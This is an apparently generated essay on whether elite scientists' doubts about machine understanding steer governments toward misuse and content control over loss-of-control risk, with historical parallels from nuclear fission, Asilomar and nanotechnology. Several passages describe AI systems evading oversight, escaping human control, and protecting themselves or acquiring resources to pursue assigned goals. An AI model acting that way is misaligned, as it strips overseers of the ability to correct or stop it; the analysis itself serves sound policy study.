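# How Elite Scientists' Beliefs About Machine Understanding Shape Which AI Risks Governments Prioritize

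## What "understanding" means here, and how a scientist's belief can reach a government mandate

Scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand anything. Some think a chatbot strings together fitting words without grasping what they mean, while others think such systems do grasp meaning, or soon will. Both camps include elite scientists, meaning researchers whose major prize, academy seat, institute directorship or advisory role gives them direct access to policymakers.

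Governments have had to decide which dangers of AI to work on first. The United Kingdom founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. China's lead AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also regulates the country's internet content.

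One hypothesis is that leading scientists' doubts about machine understanding have led governments to build safety programs around people who abuse AI and around what AI systems may say, and to neglect the risk that people lose control of AI. If so, a dispute that looks philosophical is affecting how governments spend public money, and if the scientists are mistaken, governments are neglecting a real danger. If the hypothesis is wrong, changing the scientists' minds would do little to change government priorities, which may instead come from politics or from the fact that criminals already use AI for fraud and hacking.

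### What the word covers

Machine understanding is the disputed property of grasping meaning or modeling the world, rather than just producing fitting outputs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the word has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. People who argue about it often mean different things by it.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues use two imaginary programs to show how the definition of understanding affects which system counts as understanding better. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², and gets 76% right because the formula ignores air friction. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better on an ability-based account, which defines understanding by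 performance. A model-based account looks at what a system has inside and favors EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Some philosophers add further requirements, such as the right causal history or conscious experience.

Which of these accounts a scientist has in mind matters a good deal for policy. If understanding is an ability, "AI does not understand" means that AI fails at things, which usually makes it less dangerous. If understanding requires consciousness, the same sentence does not rule out any ability. An official who hears only the sentence cannot tell which meaning the scientist intended.

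Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, divide participants in the debate into "anthropomorphisers", who freely apply words like "understanding" to language models, "deflationists", who want only statistical terms, and "indifferentists", who think the question doesn't matter so long as the outputs are good. They reject all three positions. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case needs to know whether the model tracks the causes of the disease. A high benchmark score is not enough, because a model can earn it with shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a deflationist who distinguishes pattern-matching that tracks causes from pattern-matching that does not is using the concept of understanding under another name. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a deliberately minimal definition of understanding,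 which does not require consciousness: having an internal model that captures some regularities of its subject and supports adequate predictions.

### Four claims that people run together

The deflationary view is that AI systems have less understanding, ability or promise than their performance suggests. Stated that broadly, it covers at least four separate claims:

- AI has no understanding.
- AI is weak today.
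- Present methods will not reach general AI (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.
- AI has no goals of its own.

A person can hold any one of these without the others.

The classic argument that AI understands nothing is the Chinese room. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to answer questions passed in from outside. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so its understanding is also "zero", not partial. He was arguing against "strong AI", the thesis that the right program literally gives a computer a mind, and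 did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument in three steps. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

Critics have mostly attacked Searle's inference that because he understands no Chinese, nothing in the room does. According to the systems reply, the whole arrangement of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors, and he still would not know the word for hamburger. Defenders of the "virtual mind" reply respond that running the program might create a second mind, and Searle's ignorance would not show that this mind lacked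 understanding. Defenders of the robot reply concede that the man in the room understands nothing, but argue that a computer with cameras and limbs could connect symbols to things. Philosophers still disagree about these replies, but nobody disputes that Searle stipulated perfect answers from the room. This matters for risk because his argument denies understanding to a machine that performs as well as a person, so it cannot also show that machines perform badly.

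The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the claim that AI is weak today. It is the second edition of an assessment that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The February 2026 report, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but it did not infer that future systems would lack them too. It described the relevant abilities as improving, took no position on machine consciousness, and discussed at length how a system might come to pursue goals its developers never intended.

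Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, holds the third claim or something close to it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the field needed new research ideas. When Patel remarked that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding, Sutskever did not dispute it. The Decoder (2025) later reported his clarification that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that had raised $3 billion to build AI far beyond human ability, and his doubts are about how to get there.

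The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that AI will have goals of its own, or at least the goal of ruling anyone. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes a passage in which he attributes the despot's hunger for power to natural selection in one species of primate and denies that it is an inevitable feature of intelligent systems. He can hold this view however intelligent he thinks machines are.

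### How one claim slides into another

People move between these claims without noticing. Searle did so in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of October 9, 2014. He argued that computers have no consciousness and therefore no real motives, so the prospect of superintelligent computers killing people on their own initiative "is not a real danger". Levine noted in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that, on Searle's view, computers can still be dangerous if people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Searle's belief about consciousness thus becomes a reason to worry only about misuse.

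The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered the review in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It drew on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worried about systems' ability to make high-quality decisions, whether or not they are conscious. If a designer gives a capable system an objective that leaves out something people care about, the system may push the omitted thing to an extreme. A capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with the assigned task. Russell's reply weakens Searle's argument and the inference from "no goals of its own" to "no danger", since a system can do the same harm while pursuing a goal it was given. But the reply holds only if systems become capable enough, contrary to the second and third claims.

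The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a blog post that MIRI answered alongside Searle's review, Brooks told readers to relax because AI was weak and general AI very distant. He wrote that it would take spectacular luck to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. He cited a study of 95 past forecasts that found experts predicted the arrival of human-level AI no better than anyone else. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that if nobody can forecast the date, nobody can be confident that it is far off.

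People also take a model's weaknesses as evidence that it understands nothing. Keller and Eisenmann trace this to the assumption that a machine either has a mental capacity at the human level or lacks it entirely, so that any failure proves the lack. In one experiment they discuss, Ullman took a standard puzzle in which a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and made the bag transparent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved the original puzzle but often failed to register that a character could now see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that language models probably have no theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared once the text spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that the models lacked knowledge about transparent bags rather than a theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann also reject the argument that a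 system trained only to predict the next word must be simple inside, since evolution selects animals only for survival and reproduction and still produced complex behavior such as holding territories and forming friendships.

### Misuse, content control and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Their examples are fraud and other crimes involving AI-generated content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Systemic risks come from wide adoption of AI and include lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves.

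Loss of control belongs under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. It is the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues use a strict version, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they leave aside the slower process in which people hand over decisions through over-reliance. For loss of control to happen, a system needs sufficient capabilities, such as long-range planning and evading oversight, and a propensity to use them harmfully. People must also deploy it somewhere that gives it the access to do damage. In a note, Bengio and colleagues define each capability purely by observable outputs and effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

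The four deflationary claims differ greatly in how much they bear on those three conditions. "AI is weak today" and "present methods will not reach general AI" bear on capabilities. "AI has no goals of its own" bears on propensity, subject to Russell's objection. "AI has no understanding", in Searle's sense, bears on none of the three. Experts can also find catastrophe implausible without holding a deflationary belief. Some experts who doubt it think AI will never have the capabilities, but others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time.

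The classification rightly omits content control, which is something states do rather than a kind of harm. Content control means state rules on what AI systems may say, including political censorship and ideological requirements. It overlaps slightly with the control of misuse. Official documents may use "safety" both for a rule against faked videos in a fraud scheme, which addresses a crime, and for a rule that a chatbot must not criticize the government, which protects the state from speech.

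### From belief to budget

The hypothesis needs a mechanism, and the proposed one has five links.

1. A scientist holds a belief about what AI is or what it can do.
2. The belief shapes an estimate of likelihood. Someone who expects present methods to stall will give loss of control a low probability for decades.
3. Officials combine such estimates with a sense of how bad each harm would be, and rank the risks. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, has a formal method for this; elsewhere the ranking may never reach paper.
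4. The government writes the top of the ranking into a mandate, the tasks it formally gives an institute or regulator.
5. The institute hires staff, builds tests and spends its budget on those tasks.

The last link feeds back into the second. An institute with no mandate to test for loss of control will gather little evidence about it, and people can then mistake the lack of evidence for confirmation that the risk is small. Officials also rank only the harms they have already chosen to consider. This choice of which harms count as the problem, called risk framing, happens before anyone measures them.

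Scientists can enter the chain at several points. They can give a minister an estimate in a private briefing, which usually leaves no public record. The head of an institute decides which tests to build, within the mandate and sometimes at its edges. Scientists who help draft technical standards turn a broad priority into specific requirements, and a risk they leave out may go untested for years. Public letters and articles spread through the press, which tends to report the conclusion without the reasoning. After Russell published a warning about superintelligent machines with Stephen Hawking and two other co-authors, MIRI complained that most people would take away only that Hawking found AI scary.

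Advisory panels provide the clearest record of how scientists' beliefs reach governments. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members to the panel that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. The printed list of nominators includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends no specific policies. Their work can change an official's estimate of how likely a risk is, but the government decides how to rank the risks.

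An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that estimate. Suppose misuse has a 20% chance of causing a harm of size 1, and loss of control has a probability p of causing a harm of size 100. The expected harm, which is probability times size, is 0.2 for misuse and 100p for loss of control. The two are equal when p = 0.002, or one chance in 500.

| Probability p of loss of control | Expected harm, misuse | Expected harm, loss of control | Ranks first |
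|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Misuse |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Misuse |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 | Loss of control |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1 | Loss of control |

Suppose a scientist puts p at 0.3% and a busy official rounds to the nearest whole percent. The 0.3% becomes zero, so loss of control, which had ranked first, now has an expected harm of zero. Rounding reverses the ranking for any p between 0.2% and 0.5%. It also makes the size of the harm irrelevant, because a p of zero gives zero whether the harm is 100 or 10,000. "Very unlikely" and "impossible" are therefore very different advice, even though they may sound alike in a briefing. Brooks's argument supports at most "very unlikely", while Searle's, if it worked, would support "impossible".

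Officials have sound reasons to depart from this arithmetic. Nobody knows p, or the size of the harm, nearly this precisely. Money may also do more good against the second-ranked risk if people know how to reduce it but have little idea how to reduce the first. A government can therefore put misuse first without treating any risk as zero.

A scientist's belief can only have influenced a government's decision if the scientist stated it before the government decided. This timing is weak evidence of influence, because many people state many beliefs before any decision, and ministers can pick advisers who already agree with them. The evidence is stronger if officials repeat the scientist's reasoning in their own texts. For example, a strategy that puts misuse first because AI is "only a tool" without a will of its own relies on the fourth claim, and a reader can trace where that claim came from.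 Even then, officials may have borrowed the argument to justify a choice they had made on other grounds.

The strongest evidence is a government priority that changes when scientists' beliefs change, especially if nothing else changed at the time. A dramatic accident, for example, could alarm scientists and ministers at the same time without either group influencing the other. Evidence against the hypothesis would include a government that works on loss of control even though its leading scientists doubt machine understanding, or one whose mandates stay focused on misuse even though its most prominent scientists are alarmed.

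## Nuclear energy, gene splicing and nanotechnology: how scientists' judgments set earlier risk agendas

Governments had to decide which dangers of nuclear energy, gene splicing and nanotechnology deserved attention before anyone could measure them, and they relied on scientists to tell them what each technology could do. The scientists were sometimes wrong, and sometimes they were right for reasons that had little to do with their best-known arguments.

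### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1941

Ernest Rutherford, who directed the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, was the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected to use atomic energy were talking "moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

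He was thinking of the machine that John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, two physicists at the Cavendish, had used in 1932 to split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. At one million electron volts per proton, the machine used nearly six million times the energy it released.

Newspapers left out Rutherford's qualifications. In *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), the Otago Daily Times printed a London cable, headed "A Theory Exploded", reporting that experiments had proved the hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. Several prominent American scientists told the Associated Press that they agreed with Rutherford, though Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley said that hitting more nuclei was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more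 remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau had already seen a gap in the argument in 1934. He agreed that charged particles looked hopeless, but said that if neutrons could start a reaction that released more neutrons, everything would change.

Rutherford may have been less dismissive in private. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the British government's Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that work on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defense. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether this was idle talk. The historian John Jenkin argues, according to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he feared a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, the public statement is a poor guide to what Rutherford believed, and he may have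 told officials something different from what they read in the newspapers.

The remark did provoke Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London. By his later account, he was thinking about it on a walk that fall when he saw how it might be wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and wanted it kept secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty agreed to it in 1936. Szilard could not name an element that worked, and parts of the patent relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist, so the War Office may have had reasons for its lack of interest besides Rutherford's opinion.

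Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists soon established that each split, or fission, released two or three neutrons. That made a chain reaction possible in principle, but it didn't show that anyone could build a bomb.

#### How the estimate fell from tons to a kilogram

A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium before they hit anything. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume, which grows with the cube of the radius, while the surface grows with the square, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount of material at which neutron production just makes up for the losses.

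The first published estimate of how much uranium a chain reaction would need came from the French physicist Francis Perrin. According to Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, Perrin calculated in May 1939 that it would take about 40 metric tons of uranium oxide, or 12 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried a bomb that heavy. Perrin had assumed natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238, a form of the element that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Slowing the neutrons with water was a possible way around this, but a slow reaction would push the material apart before much of it had split, and the explosion would be little stronger than an ordinary one.

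In early 1940 Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits easily. Peierls had published a formula for critical conditions the year before but, as Reed notes in *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, had not put numbers into it because he had no reliable ones. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) used rough guesses to estimate a critical mass of 600 grams and suggested about one kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

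*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) puts the modern value of the critical mass at about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate, and attributes the error to their overestimate of how readily uranium-235 splits. In their formula, the critical radius is proportional to the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius. If nuclei are half as easy to hit as assumed, the critical mass is therefore eight times as large. Most of the drop from tons to a kilogram came from considering a different material, and the rest came from this overestimate.

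#### From Birmingham to Washington

Frisch and Peierls took their memorandum to Marcus Oliphant, the head of their department. Oliphant sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare, and Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a group to examine it. The group became known by its code name, the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to be consultants.

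In their memorandum, they also put the danger of a German bomb first, warning that Germany might already be developing the weapon and that the only effective answer would be a threat to use the same weapon in return. They expected radiation to kill many civilians, which they thought might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. Fear of a German bomb became the main reason for urgency over the next two years, while the concern about civilian deaths had little effect on British and American policy.

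The MAUD Committee (1941) told the government that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. A plant producing about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost roughly £5 million. The committee said it was unsure of the critical size but thought it very unlikely that the error was large enough to overturn its conclusions.

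Simple arithmetic shows that it was right about that. If a bomb needs 46 kilograms rather than 11, a plant with that output takes about a month and a half to produce enough material instead of eleven days. That is a serious delay but still leaves a usable weapon. If a bomb needs two tons, the same plant takes more than five years. The government needed to know that the answer was in kilograms, but it didn't need the exact number.

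American scientists were working mostly on uranium as a source of power. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) note in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton still assumed in May 1941 that a bomb would use slow neutrons. The Academy's next report, in July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. A few days later he received a draft of the MAUD findings. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this draft changed the direction of the American effort, partly because President Franklin Roosevelt trusted the scientists behind it. Bush asked Compton to study the question again, and specifically to address critical mass.

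According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, without waiting for the answer. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but to stop short of production. Compton reported in November that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms. Roosevelt sent back his written approval on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The new estimate clearly sped up the research, since Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly before the United States was at war. Its effect on the later decision to build is harder to judge, because by then the country was at war and feared that Germany was ahead.

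#### The German program and the argument about Heisenberg

Germany had excellent physicists and, from September 1939, a military uranium project. The project's intellectual leader was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate who had supervised Peierls's doctorate. In a report to the army dated December 1939 and February 1940, Heisenberg wrote that an explosion required almost pure uranium-235. He had named the right material slightly before Frisch did, but in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, Meyer and Schwarz (2015) found no derivation of a bomb's critical mass in the report. Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb program was the lack of a German counterpart to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which left officials with no scientific basis for committing large resources.

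Historians still disagree about how much uranium-235 Heisenberg thought a bomb needed. After the war the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. On the evening after the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg spoke of needing tons, and Hahn asked why he used to say 50 kilograms. In a lecture to the others eight days later, Heisenberg gave a critical radius of 6.2 centimeters, which corresponds to roughly 20 kilograms. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he had given figures from ten kilograms to several tons over the years, and was probably also the source of an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms that reached the German army in 1942.

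Historians and physicists have drawn very different conclusions from this. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied mission to find the German scientists, thought they had not understood how a bomb works. Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg believed throughout the war that the critical mass was hopelessly large. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread a ratio in the 1939 report, mistaking neutrons from an outside source for neutrons produced inside the uranium. The journalist Thomas Powers believes that Heisenberg deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Hans Bethe, who worked on the American bomb, thought Heisenberg never calculated the critical mass during the war because he was not trying to build a bomb.

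Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks the main reason was time. Officials and scientists expected to win the war before anyone could finish a bomb. Popp and colleagues accept that the Nazi state never started a large program, but reject Walker's view that the scientists worked as hard as they could. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), a letter in Nature, also disputes his evidence that Heisenberg knew the right order of magnitude for the critical mass, because the 1942 report Walker cites mentions a small critical mass only in passing, for plutonium. The recordings will probably not settle the matter, because the British transcribed only the parts they considered important, mostly in English translation, and reused the original disks (*The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, Physics Today, 2022).

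If the German army did receive an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in 1942, it had nearly the same range that Compton gave Bush and still gave up the project, perhaps partly because of the cost. Popp and colleagues calculate that the American uranium plants cost about $1.2 billion, and conclude that Germany could not have built their equivalent during the war. A low critical mass made it reasonable to consider a bomb, but a government also needed money, time and a reason to want one.

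### Gene splicing, 1973 to 1979

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed that they could cut DNA from different sources, join the pieces into what is called recombinant DNA, and have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment that would have given *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. Colleagues had asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out and infected people, and he had no good answer.

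The biologists brought the problem to the government themselves. After a conference in the summer of 1973, its chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about possible hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put DNA from tumor viruses into bacteria. Scientists largely kept to the pause. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that fall.

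About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how gene-splicing research could resume. Most were molecular biologists. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, said at the opening that the meeting would not cover biological weapons or the ethics of changing human genes. That left the risk that a scientist would accidentally make a dangerous organism and let it escape.

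Even on this question the experts disagreed. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed restrictions. Nobody had a record of accidents to go by, so the organizers proposed precautions in proportion to the guessed hazard of each experiment. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, promoted a second barrier to supplement sealed rooms and filtered air. He wanted researchers to use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This made agreement easier, because people who disagreed about how dangerous an organism was could still agree to use one that would not survive there.

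#### From the meeting to containment levels

NIH turned the proposal into binding rules for the research it funded. Its guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, the type of sealed facility used for the most dangerous germs. A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, rated how weakened the bacteria were. At EK2, no more than one cell in a hundred million could survive outside special laboratory conditions. Experiments that inserted random pieces of primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, on the theory that our close relatives were the most likely to carry viruses that could harm us.

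The guidelines also banned several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. They did not bind private companies, and they did little to address whether society wanted the technology, a question some people outside biology were asking. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board listened to both sides for months and let the work go ahead with some extra conditions. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

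Biologists meanwhile became less worried. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ whatever DNA it received. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then tested a case close to the original worry by putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less able to cause infection than the virus itself. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted whole classes of experiments and lowered the required containment for most others. NIH relaxed them further over the next few years. Nobody has reported an outbreak from a recombinant organism of the kind the 1974 letter warned about.

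#### What the agenda left out

Susan Wright, a historian of science, is more critical. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that the biologists reduced a broad social question to a technical one that only they could answer. By her account, participants in the Falmouth workshop agreed that K-12 would not cause epidemics but were less certain about other hazards, such as infections of individual laboratory workers. She says the summaries that reached policymakers were more reassuring than the discussion. She also attributes much of the relaxation of the rules to commercial and international competition. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge residents' board and later on NIH's advisory committee, likewise stressed in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that whoever defines a problem also decides which experts are needed to solve it.

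Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University makes a broader criticism in *Remembering the Future* (2015), an essay on the legacy of Asilomar. He argues that the meeting became a model in which scientists declare which futures are realistic and the public may discuss only those. Under this model, lawmakers wait for scientists to announce that a technology is ready for debate, by which time many choices have already been made.

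Berg and other organizers argued that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. They had about three and a half days, and laboratories around the world were waiting for an answer. Scientists who argued over containment until the last morning were unlikely to have agreed on the ethics of changing human genes, which nobody could yet do. This argument is convincing for Asilomar itself but less so for the following years, when NIH and Congress had plenty of time to take up the omitted questions and still mostly discussed containment.

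Weapons were among those omitted questions, and the danger was not just theoretical. The Soviet Union, whose biologists attended Asilomar, had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the same time, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was persuading the country's leaders that the new molecular biology could be used for weapons. They created Biopreparat, a network of seemingly civilian institutes with a secret military purpose. Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

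A longer agenda probably would not have stopped a secret state program. The convention had no inspection system, and biologists could not have supplied one. Still, a public discussion of weapons might have led more people in the West to ask what the Soviet institutes were doing. The two programs also started from opposite judgments about what to do with gene splicing. Ovchinnikov told his government that it was militarily useful, while the Asilomar organizers did not deny this but left it for others to deal with.

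### Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2006

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced many readers to nanotechnology with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins from instructions, and Drexler thought engineers could build assemblers that worked with many more materials.

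Assemblers would have to copy themselves to be of much use. An assembler that placed a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon, or 6 × 10²³ atoms. But if it consisted of a billion atoms itself, it could make a copy of itself in one second. After a minute of doubling there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers, which together could finish the 12 grams in less than a millisecond. The same arithmetic led Drexler to warn about machines that escaped control and turned the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario that became famous as "gray goo".

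The idea reached politicians before most chemists paid attention to it. Drexler testified to Al Gore's Senate subcommittee in 1992. In 2000 President Bill Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and a few months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired that scientists should give up research on self-replicating technologies. His article created a public relations problem for researchers who hoped the initiative would fund them.

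#### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a molecule of 60 carbon atoms, had lobbied for the initiative. In Scientific American in September 2001, he gave two reasons why Drexler's machines could never work. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves perhaps 5 to 15 atoms near the place where the bond forms, all within about a nanometer. An assembler would need a "finger" to control each atom, and the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, which was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

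Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His designs brought one reactive molecule up to another and let them react through ordinary chemistry, without controlling each atom separately. He also pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the protein-building machines of cells, which position molecules and release the products without getting stuck. If Smalley's objections ruled out every machine that builds molecules this way, they would also rule out living things.

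Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in letters that Chemical & Engineering News printed on December 1, 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes work in water and asked how such a system could make silicon chips or steel. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water or enzymes and would control reactions through mechanical positioning. Smalley objected that this ignored how chemistry happens, because pushing two molecules together does not guarantee the desired reaction. He ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children".

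Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley attacked a design that Drexler did not defend and then moved to another objection. Smalley's argument about evidence was stronger, because Drexler could offer calculations and an analogy with cells, but nobody had built even a simple version of the general-purpose machine he described. The debate did not settle whether assemblers were possible, but many readers remembered it as a Nobel laureate's proof that they were not.

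#### Washington and London turn to particles

Two days after those letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used every day, in which molecules arrange themselves. Drexler's supporters blamed lobbying by researchers and businesses for the change. The letters came too late to influence the act, which Congress had passed in November, but Smalley's 2001 article and his work in Washington came early enough to have influenced it.

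Congress moved money away from Drexler's version of the technology but still asked the National Research Council to study its risks. The clause ordering a study of responsible development listed self-replicating machines first, followed by their release into the environment.

In Britain, Prince Charles raised worries about nanotechnology in 2003, which newspapers reported as a fear of gray goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. Their July 2004 report found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The academies were much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which were already in some sunscreens. Nanoparticles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, and some are small enough to get deep into the lungs or enter cells. The academies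 recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals, and that factories and laboratories handle them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise.

By then Drexler had also moved away from the gray goo scenario. In a June 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory with its machines fixed in place would be more efficient and could not replicate out of control. They considered an accident unlikely and worried more about governments or others deliberately building weapons with the technology. The Royal Society's focus on particles did not address that danger.

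The National Research Council delivered its review, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. Its committee interpreted the feasibility question more broadly than the act required and also examined Drexler's kind of manufacturing. It found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, but it did not call them impossible, and it recommended experiments that could test the theory. Its answer was more cautious than either Smalley's or Drexler's.

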